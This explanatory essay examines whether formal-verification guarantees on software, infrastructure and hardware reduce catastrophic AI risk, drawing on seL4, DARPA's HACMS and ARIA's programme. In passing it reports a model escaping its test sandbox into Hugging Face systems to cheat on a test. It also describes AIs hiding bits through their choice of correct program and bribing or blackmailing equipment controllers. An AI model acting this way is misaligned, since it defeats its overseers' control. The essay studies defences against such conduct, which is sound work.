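# Do narrow provable safety guarantees reduce catastrophic AI risk?

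## What is a narrow safety guarantee, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification. Engineers already apply it to operating systems, aircraft controllers and computer chips. A proof covers all possible inputs, whereas testing, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes, can try only finitely many. A system that passes every test may therefore still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

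In the 2020s, some AI researchers proposed formal verification as a defence against the dangers of advanced AI. The most ambitious proposals would prove that an AI system's actions are safe in the world at large, including people. A narrow safety guarantee is a proof of safety limited to a technical domain where nobody has to predict human behaviour, such as software, hardware, industrial control systems, laboratory machines or the programs that AI systems write. Advocates think even these narrower guarantees would make an AI-driven catastrophe much less likely.

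### A pump and its theorem

For example, a waterworks might have a pump that feeds a pressure vessel. A small computer switches the pump on and off and accepts orders from operators over a network. The vessel can safely hold pressure up to a limit, P, of 10 bar. The engineers want to prove that, if assumptions A hold, the pressure stays below P for every sequence of network messages.

"Pressure stays below P" is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must never do. To prove anything about pressure, the engineers also need a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. For the pump, this model describes how fast the pressure can rise, how far the gauge can err and how often the computer checks it. The verifier is the program that checks the proof. The trusted base is everything assumed rather than proved: the chip, the relay that cuts the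 pump's power, the verifier itself and the assumptions A.

The words "for every sequence of network messages" matter most for security, because the theorem still holds even if an intruder takes over an operator's workstation and sends any orders they like, thousands a second.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme for AI that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. An AI system's output takes effect only after the verifier has shown that the output meets the specification relative to the world model. (A checker in this position is called a gatekeeper; simpler gatekeepers apply a fixed rule and need no proof.) The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper grades specifications from 0, for none, to 7, for one that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts.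 The pump's specification would be at about 3, the level for hand-written specifications of limited properties.

### Bounds instead of predictions

Nobody can predict exactly how fast the pressure will rise in the next second, because wear, temperature and trapped air all affect it. Suppose measurements put the rise between 0.1 and 0.3 bar per second, and the engineers allow any value from 0 to 0.4 in the model. The model then includes everything the real pump does, along with some behaviour it never shows. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and whatever the engineers prove about it also holds for the real system.

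Assume the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 bar and the computer reads it once a second. The controller's overriding rule is to switch the pump off at any reading of 9.4 bar or more, whatever the messages contain. Suppose the true pressure is below 9.9 bar at some reading. If the gauge shows less than 9.4, the true pressure is below 9.5, and one more second of pumping leaves it below 9.9. If the gauge shows 9.4 or more, the pump goes off and the pressure does not rise. Either way, the pressure is still below 9.9 at the next reading, so the same reasoning applies again for as long as the pump runs, and it does not depend on the content of the messages.

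The proof shows that the vessel is safe without predicting its pressure, which could be 3 bar or 9.8 bar at noon tomorrow. But the model's interval must include every rate at which the pressure can actually rise. If a second pump on the same pipe raises the true maximum to 0.6 bar per second, the pressure can reach 10.1 bar and the model is no longer sound. An interval can also be too wide. A model that allowed a rise of 12 bar per second would be sound, but the only controller anyone could prove safe under it would be one that never starts the pump.

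In *HyPLC*, Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019) worked through a real case of this kind at a small water-treatment plant built for research. They write the theorem as `A → [{ctrl; plant}*] S`, which means that if A holds at the start, S holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant responds. The existing program closed a tank's inlet valve when the water reached a trigger level that engineers had chosen by trial. This was unsafe because nothing limited the flow rate, so the tank could overflow between two readings. The corrected program, which they proved safe, closes the valve whenever the inflow rate exceeds the room left in the tank divided by the time to the next reading.

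The calculation can also include the chance that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the pump, an error rate of one in a billion per second gives a lower bound of about 97 per cent over a year. At one in a million per second, the lower bound falls to about 92 per cent after a day.

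### How the theorem can hold and the pump still be unsafe

Even if the engineers' proof is correct, the vessel can still burst, because assumption A may be false at this particular plant. A contractor may have connected that second pump, or an intruder may have tampered with the gauge so that it always shows 5 bar. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which uses a scaled-down water plant as its example, describes how falsified sensor signals can make a pump run on an empty tank and damage itself. Designers can reduce what they assume but not eliminate it. For example, the controller in *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) keeps a plant within safe limits during attacks on its sensors and actuators, as long as the attackers cannot reach a chosen subset of them.

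The rest of the trusted base can fail too. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart, and is probably the best-known verified software. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, states that the proofs hold only if the hardware works as specified, is used within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with.

Sometimes the plant does not behave like its model. Garcia and colleagues compared four days of records from the testbed with a simplified version of the program it was running. The valves and pump departed from the program in 439 of about 40,000 stretches of operation. Most of these departures were harmless and came from start-up or slight overshoots near a switching level.

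The specification can also leave out something important. A controller that never starts the pump satisfies the theorem but leaves the town without water. An attacker who blocks commands to a different pump, the one chemical dosing depends on, can spoil the water while the pressure stays below P. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example from programming, in which the requirement is to sort a list but the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The paper also uses 182 small programs whose formal specifications deliberately differ from the plain-English requirements, and every one passed verification. Because the cases were chosen to pass, the result doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice,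 but it does show that the verifier gives no warning when they do.

The specification gap is the difference between what engineers have proved and what people needed to be true. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, divide it into a requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people want, and a model gap, between the model and the real world. A proof closes the gap that testing leaves when it misses an input on which the system breaks its written requirements, but it closes neither of these two. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed, because any fuller description of the world is another model with omissions. The developers of seL4 acknowledge on their website that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

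There are exceptions, and the case for narrow guarantees relies on them. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that must output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of 8-bit inputs. Both gaps can close because the requirement fits on one line and the model can include every input. But they close only for that property, and timing, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need a separate requirement and model.

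### Why advocates leave people out

The pump is between the adder and a conversation, but much closer to the adder. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and say that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead that the model include every action a person might take, and that the specification be required to hold for each one. The pump theorem treats its operators this way.

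That works because the limit on pressure holds whatever the operators send. But a specification might instead be about people themselves, for instance that nobody who follows a chatbot's advice comes to harm. A reader might do almost anything next, so a sound model of the reader rules out almost nothing, which is the same problem as with the 12-bar-per-second pump. Natural language adds another difficulty, because whether a sentence is harmful advice depends on who reads it and on countless facts about their situation, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. The behavior of a large group is sometimes easier to bound than that of one person. A grid operator, for example, can put an upper bound on a city's demand for electricity without knowing who will boil a kettle. But this kind of averaging isn't possible when an outcome depends on one person's choice, or on what one message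 leads somebody to believe.

The ambitious and modest versions of the programme have largely the same authors. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for guarantees on household robots and medical advisers, but add that provable cybersecurity or verified sensors would be worth having even if the larger hopes fail. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into its *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose stated aim is to have AI agents model and verify critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems", that is, software and the machines it controls.

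One of the three main uses of narrow guarantees is to harden infrastructure, which means changing a system so that whole classes of attack no longer work. Amorim, Kann and colleagues did this for the automated warehouse of a model factory in *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024). An intruder in the control unit could cause a collision by ordering the machinery to store an item when all nine bays were full. Amorim and colleagues proved that the system cannot reach an unsafe state if its commands follow a certain protocol. They then placed a checker in front of the machinery that triggers a fail-safe if a command breaks the protocol. They assume that the attacker can send any command but cannot tamper with the operating system, the hardware and its drivers, the messaging software or the checker.

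Another use is to secure software, and seL4 is the standard example. Amorim and colleagues report that the proof covers about 8,000 lines of code and took 20 person-years. It rules out buffer overflows, among other errors. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the memory set aside for it, and intruders have exploited this flaw for decades.

The remaining use is the trusted tool, which is a program, controller or model that an untrusted AI makes and that people use only after proving its properties. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a language model that translates old programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Each translation would come with a proof that the new program does what the old one did and is free of specified kinds of vulnerability. Users would need to trust the specification, but not the language model.

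### Catastrophe and the pathways to it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause, or help people to cause, harm from which whole societies might not recover. The most extreme cases are human extinction and what Dalrymple and colleagues call permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future. There is no agreed minimum death toll for a catastrophe. Biased decisions, deepfakes and invasions of privacy are serious harms, but they are not catastrophic unless they contribute to a larger one.

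A pathway is a chain of events that leads from advanced AI to such an outcome. In the misuse pathway, an AI gives someone who wants to do great harm help they could not have got elsewhere, for example in making a pathogen or bringing down a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the weak cyber defences of critical infrastructure are among the largest sources of catastrophic risk today.

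An AI may also act against its operators. Designers find it hard to specify what they want, and a system may learn a different goal from the one they specified. If it is also more capable than the people trying to stop it, they will probably fail. Krentsel and colleagues describe a small, non-lethal case from July 2026. An OpenAI model being tested for its hacking skills broke out of its isolated test environment through an unknown flaw, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the test.

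Conflict and racing can cause a catastrophe even if no user is malicious and no AI system disobeys. Governments or companies that fear falling behind may deploy systems before making them safe, or hand military decisions to software that escalates a crisis faster than anyone can stop it. Humans could also lose control slowly, perhaps without any crisis, as firms, ministries and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems that are quicker or cheaper, until people can no longer take those decisions back. A catastrophe could combine several of these causes, for example if a company racing its competitors releases a system that then acts against its operators.

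Advocates expect a lot from guarantees on machines and code. In an earlier version of its programme thesis, ARIA hoped that the resulting resilience would reduce the risk from "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level. Critics answer that the worst outcomes come about through what people decide, what they come to believe and whom they obey, and that proofs about a pump or a kernel don't cover these.

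## How are narrow guarantees supposed to lower the risk?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, endangers us only when its computations lead to harmful actions in the world. If the harm has to pass through a network, a laboratory machine or a weapon, people can defend themselves at that point without understanding the AI. The case for narrow guarantees rests on the following premises.

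1. An AI-driven catastrophe needs some step in the digital or physical world, such as a break-in, a synthesised pathogen or a large amount of computing power.
2. On many pathways, at least one such step falls in a technical domain that engineers understand well enough to write a specification and a sound model.
3. A proof can rule out that step for every attacker, however capable, as long as the trusted base holds.
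4. AI makes these proofs cheap enough, and owners install the proved systems widely enough, before attackers get there.
5. Attackers who find the step closed have no other way to the same result at a similar cost.

If these premises hold, narrow guarantees make a catastrophe considerably less likely. Mathematics supports only the premise about what a proof can rule out. The others depend on engineering, economics and the attackers' other options, and all of them have to hold for the same pathway. The opening premise fits a slow loss of control poorly, because ministries that hand their decisions to AI are using working systems as intended, and there is no break-in to block.

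### Taking away the way in

The most direct use of a proof is to remove the flaws that a hostile person or AI would exploit. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that Anthropic's latest models found thousands of vulnerabilities. One had gone unnoticed in the Linux kernel since 2003, and another for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit it with unusual care. Experts gave some guidance, and a brief script had the model check the files one at a time for flaws and confirm that an attacker could use them.

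Defenders can run the same script, and Ammann thinks they should. But better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, and defenders must also install each fix on old systems that can rarely be switched off. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable memory errors and its owners find and fix 90. An attacker needs only one of the other ten, or one of the 90 before its fix is installed. A proof that the program has no such errors rules out attacks that depend on them.

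A security guarantee lowers the risk only if the proof covers the way attackers would get in. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a proof of this would not stop an attacker who tricks an employee out of a password. They also recount that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. Formally verifying the lock would not have stopped someone from entering that code.

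Attackers also pick the weakest system, so verifying a few programs in a large network may achieve little. ARIA is therefore interested in components that protect a lot of older equipment at once. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) suggests a formally verified firewall, a device that controls which traffic may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for communications that once ran over dedicated wires. A verified firewall could secure those connections without replacing the old machinery behind it. It would still let through a harmful command from someone authorised to send commands.

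Tegmark and Omohundro also want to protect the AI systems themselves. If outsiders cannot break into a developer's computers, they cannot steal a powerful model and use it for their own ends. This benefit doesn't require securing the whole economy, but it doesn't help with models that developers release openly.

### Guarding the machines an attacker needs

Some attacks require a particular machine. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building secure hardware into it that checks each request against a formal specification before the machine acts, which they call a provable contract. A request might include a cryptographic signature or a proof about the program someone wants to run. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases its keys. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the specialised chips that run AI and the factories that make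 those chips.

Part of the appeal is that hardware can't be bribed. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the small groups of people who now control the most dangerous equipment. They don't want to give that control to an AI either, so they would write down the exact conditions for each action and have hardware enforce them.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and releases it from drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each run only with a proof of safety. Any one of these barriers would be enough to stop the attack. If each of the four failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail together only one time in 10,000. But if they shared a flawed chip design or a signing key that someone could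 steal, all four could fail together close to one time in ten.

Choke points only help if attackers need the guarded machine. Attackers could avoid the gatekeeper by using an old DNA synthesiser that lacks one, or a new one from a country outside the scheme. The gatekeeper also needs a rule that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. For DNA, the simplest rule is to allow only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, but the board must then make the hard judgement about which sequences are safe.

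Somebody must also be able to change the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a further layer of contracts, which might set out a voting procedure for updates. Anyone who gains control of the vote then controls the machine, and no proof about the hardware prevents that. They also acknowledge that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that saboteurs can easily disable a device that shuts itself down when it detects tampering.

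### Getting work out of an AI that nobody trusts

The defences so far treat AI as a possible attacker, but advocates also want to use it to make trusted tools, such as the C-to-Rust translations that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine. Each program would come with a proof, and a checker that the AI had no part in writing would accept or reject that proof. People could run an accepted program even if they knew the AI was hostile, provided that the specification ruled out everything they had reason to fear.

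The method relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark mentions a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is about 350 lines of Python. A person can read the checker even if the proofs it accepts are too long for anyone to read. Finding proofs is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into halves cuts the search from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. With n = 20, that reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million. They hope that language models, like good human programmers, will be able to guess where to make the split.

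Tegmark also describes a demonstration he did with Ziming Liu. They trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted a Python program from it. They translated the program into Dafny, a language for verified programming, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact, undisputed specification, which is rare among the jobs people would want to give an advanced AI.

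A correct answer can still be dangerous if the AI was free to choose among many correct answers. Suppose 1,024 programs meet the specification. The AI can use its choice of program to pass ten bits of hidden information to an accomplice (log₂ 1,024 = 10), or it can favour a program with a side effect that the specification overlooks. In January 2025, Ammann replied to critics by proposing that the AI should also have to prove that its solution is the only one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This requirement suits calculations with one right answer better than ordinary software, which people can usually write correctly in many ways. Where it is too strict, engineers could instead limit how much choice the AI has.

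This approach also fails if people let the same AI act without a proof through another channel, which they may do whenever the checked version is slower or less useful. Even if they don't, some need for trust remains. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA notes that as proof search scales up, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. AI systems will help draft these. ARIA concedes that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and lists as an open question whether it should assume that leading models stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

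### Evidence for rivals, and time to use it

When a company announces that it kept a training run below an agreed size, its competitors have to trust the claim. If the company also provides a machine-checkable proof, they can verify it with their own copy of the checker. In its original 2024 thesis, ARIA imagined a shared platform on which several parties would verify certificates from one another's AI systems, as evidence that the systems complied with international rules. Ammann added in January 2025 that the parties could use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Companies could then show that they had stayed within a computing limit without revealing their methods.

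For this to work, the proof has to be about the system actually running. A company could prove things about one model and deploy another, or train in an undeclared data centre. ARIA's 2026 thesis treats this as an unsolved problem. Solving it probably requires hardware that both sides trust to record what was run, so the evidence depends on the same tamper-resistance as the gatekeepers.

The rivals must also want an agreement. ARIA's original thesis included a simplified game in which the players choose whether to commit to a long period of using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The outcome depends on how many years the period lasts and how much of unconstrained AI's profit the players can earn during it. ARIA estimated that the players currently expect 30 years and 3 per cent, which gives a deadlock in which nobody wants the deal. It hoped that a successful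 programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, and thought that the actual figures might then be 10 years and 20 per cent.

With those numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Players hold back when they doubt that the others will cooperate, and checkable evidence can remove that doubt. Such evidence would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. It would expose defectors, but someone would still have to punish them. The numbers are inputs to a simple model, so they are more useful for understanding ARIA's strategy than for predicting what governments would do.

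Guarantees could also give society more time. Ammann argued in January 2025 that secure infrastructure would make it harder for rogue people or AIs to cause large-scale havoc, which would preserve society's ability to manage the arrival of advanced AI. Research and negotiation are easier when electricity and payment systems work.

She had a range of AI systems in mind. At the lower end are systems somewhat more capable than those that greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm. The upper limit is a system that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, since it might act in ways that the engineers' world model does not include. The extra time is therefore useful only if AI stays within that range for long enough and somebody uses the time to solve the harder problems, such as how to give a very capable AI goals that people would endorse. Engineers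 can leave human behaviour out of the proofs, but whether shared evidence and extra time reduce the risk depends on what people decide to do with them.

### From the only path to a source of resilience

Tegmark and Omohundro began with a much larger claim, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

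If the axioms describe a digital system completely and no proof of its safety exists, then a violation exists, because in principle one could check every state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so engineers can easily fail to find a proof that does exist. An attacker can also fail to find a violation that exists. For example, nobody can prove that an intruder will never guess a 128-bit key, because the first guess could be right, but an attacker would need about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average.

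Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure might be safe without an explicit proof. They reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. That is a good reason to want proofs wherever engineers can get them, but it does not show that every other defence will fail. They also switch between claiming that only proof can guarantee safety, which is almost true by definition, and claiming that their approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. To support the second claim, they would have to show that each alternative is inadequate.

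Tegmark and Omohundro wanted much more than narrow guarantees. They wanted every deployed AGI to consist of code that carries a proof of its own compliance, and powerful hardware to run only such code. They also hoped to extend formal rules to contracts and governance. Tegmark added in his talk that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are.

ARIA's 2024 thesis was already more selective. It required first applications to be systems that scientists understood in outline and could measure, and whose outcomes did not depend on tiny differences in initial conditions. ARIA still hoped that the gatekeeper workflow would become a universal solution for many valuable uses of AI, and that a worldwide scientific consensus would form around it.

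By January 2025 Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, was claiming less and wrote that guaranteed safety was not a panacea. She thought it suited well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, but was poorly suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The aim was to contain a dangerous AI and get useful work from it without trying to change its goals. She expected the main strategic benefit to come from securing critical infrastructure, though many narrow applications together might have quite a wide reach.

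The smaller claim is easier to defend, but it leaves a gap in the argument. The problem is urgent because of general-purpose AI that can talk to anyone about anything, whereas the best evidence that proofs are feasible comes from closed technical systems. Advocates can close this gap only by showing that such an AI would need to go through those systems to cause a catastrophe.

ARIA was funding trial applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced two of nine projects. One would use AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid, where operators had not adopted such methods because they lacked safety guarantees.

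In November 2025 ARIA stopped a separate £18 million strand of the programme that would have paid one institution to train AI models for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple said in the interview that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because the skills it meant to pay for were likely to appear soon in ordinary commercial models. It moved the money into tools for modelling and proof.

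ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, letting the existing projects run to their scheduled end. According to the ARIA programme page, the applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense while high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation, but ARIA now says the pace of progress has proved this hypothesis false. A gatekeeper around one copy of an AI offers little protection if an attacker can get an equally capable AI without a gatekeeper.

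The May 2026 thesis also gives a political reason: a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. ARIA therefore decided to concentrate on societal resilience, which a country or a single operator can pursue without waiting for others. ARIA's other reason is the speed of AI progress. Better models make proofs easier to produce, but they also give attackers new capabilities sooner and leave owners less time to replace vulnerable systems.

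ARIA has kept to this course since. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser to the programme, and ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices as areas to address when the tools mature. It also retains some of its earlier hope for consensus, and wants working examples to change what engineers and regulators believe is achievable. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and ARIA expects that, if it succeeds, other people will build the most important applications afterwards.

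## Has formally verified software withstood attack?

ARIA's turn to cybersecurity rests on the assumption that formally verified software keeps out skilled attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the best-known test in the 2010s, a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles with formal methods, and a "red team" of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after the rebuild.

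### A drone and a helicopter

The main account is *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, which funded the program, so this is partly the funder's view of its own results. The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. One was a commercial quadcopter. The team connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves.

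The engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of what DARPA calls high-assurance code. The engineers proved that the system is free of memory errors, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. This is much less than a proof that the quadcopter flies correctly. The red team was given all the source code and design documents and spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly, but failed.

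The second phase was more realistic, because few owners can replace all their software. The engineers added a computer that ran unverified camera software on Linux alongside the code that talked to the ground station. The seL4 kernel kept the two apart. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots, in a similar way. This time the red team started with full administrator rights over the Linux part. After six weeks they had neither broken out of it nor disrupted either aircraft. In one test they destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was in the air, but everything needed for flight kept working.

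By the end of the third phase, the helicopter also had a verified monitor that overrides other software to keep it inside a permitted area. In a demonstration, neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave that area.

DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. An attacker could still jam the radio link. The comparison between the old and new quadcopters doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original had almost no security, and the engineers added authentication and a safer programming language at the same time as the proofs. Nobody attacked a version with those improvements but no proofs. The second phase is better evidence for verification, because the red team already controlled a computer on board and the kernel's separation was their main obstacle.

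### The kernel between them

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and nine more improving their proof tools. The last two figures add up to the 20 person-years that Amorim and colleagues cite. AI has since made proofs cheaper to write.

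The main theorem is that the C code does what the specification describes, whatever requests the kernel receives from the programs running on it. It follows that the code has no buffer overflows. The developers also proved that programs cannot exceed their access rights, and that engineers can configure the kernel so that no information flows between two partitions. A further proof shows that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the C code, so the guarantees don't depend on trusting the compiler. The verified kernel is only slightly slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206 to pass a standard message between programs.

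seL4's developers assume that the hardware works, that a small amount of assembly code and the startup code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory are trustworthy or under control. The proofs don't cover timing channels, in which one program works out another's secrets from how long an operation takes. The kernel enforces whatever access rights an engineer sets, so if the engineer lets the camera software write to the flight controller's memory, seL4 will allow it.

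### Bugs beside the proved code

Besides red-team attacks on particular systems, researchers have searched verified software for bugs of any kind. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. If the same valid program behaves differently when compiled by two compilers, at least one of them is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

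One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developer had proved that its output preserves the meaning of the source program. Csmith found bugs in it too. According to Fisher and colleagues, some were in the front end, which had no proof at the time, and others were in the model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. The middle of the compiler, which the proofs covered, had none of the bugs that Csmith found in the same part of every other compiler. After about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only compiler tested for which Yang and colleagues could not find wrong output. Its developer later fixed and verified the front end.

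Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading code and testing, and some could crash servers or make them return wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quoted a more encouraging passage from the paper. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a proved program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found none in the proved protocols.

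They contrasted this with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. Jones (2017) replied that the fair comparison is with systems built for the same money using other careful methods. He is right that the study doesn't show that verification is the best use of a budget, and HACMS doesn't show this either.

Cryptographic libraries have a longer record in everyday use. HACL*, a verified library, runs in Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different platforms. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, which are little more than 1 per cent of the generated code.

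Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops a newer library, libcrux. In November 2025 an outside developer, Filippo Valsorda, found that libcrux could produce different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of computer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces this to an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that some machines lack. The post also describes a related Cryspen library that numbered its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and the encryption would reuse values that must never repeat.

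In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later counted 13 vulnerabilities across the two libraries. He placed nine in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and the other four in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software sells security audits, has its own implementation of one of the same algorithms and is in an angry dispute with Cryspen, so its judgements about that company need some caution. But it published the faulty lines, so anyone can check them. In a different test, libcrux agreed with other implementations in all of about 10 million runs, according to *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2*.

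AI-written programs have had similar faults. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, a language for programming and proof. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher describes giving the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't know it was verified. The agent spent about 19 hours running the program on over 105 million malformed or unusual inputs.

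It found no memory errors in the verified application code. But it could crash lean-zip with a 156-byte archive whose header listed a file size of several exabytes, because nobody had verified the code that reads archive headers. The other bug was in the trusted base. When a Lean program requests n bytes of memory, the underlying C++ code reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then gets only 23 bytes and may write far more than that into them. This bug could affect any Lean program that read data in this way, whatever its programmers had proved about it.

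### Correct proofs of the wrong property

In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake phones and Wi-Fi routers use to agree on an encryption key keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium published KRACK, which attacks the handshake without violating either property.

The attacker holds back the phone's last reply, so the router sends its previous message again. On receiving it, the phone reinstalls the same key and resets the counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. The phone may then encrypt two packets, P₁ and P₂, with the same stream of key bits, K. The attacker sees C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, where ⊕ marks the bits where two strings differ. Since C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other without learning the key.

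The 2005 proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key. KRACK was therefore a failure of the specification and its model, and more checking of the same theorem would not have exposed it. The proof also covered only the protocol's design, not the code running on phones.

The errors that Symbolic Software found in the specification of libcrux are more mundane. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, and it is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. One step multiplies a number y by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then drop the remainder. The specification adds 1,664 instead, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in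 Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is right that the formula is wrong, but it overstates the damage by claiming that the specification's results differ from the correct ones for every input at five settings of d. At d = 11, both formulas turn 0 into 0. Another error left out a mathematical step in encryption.

In both cases the running code was correct, so the errors did not harm users. They still matter for trusted tools, because an AI asked to write a program to this specification could have produced incorrect encryption code with a valid proof.

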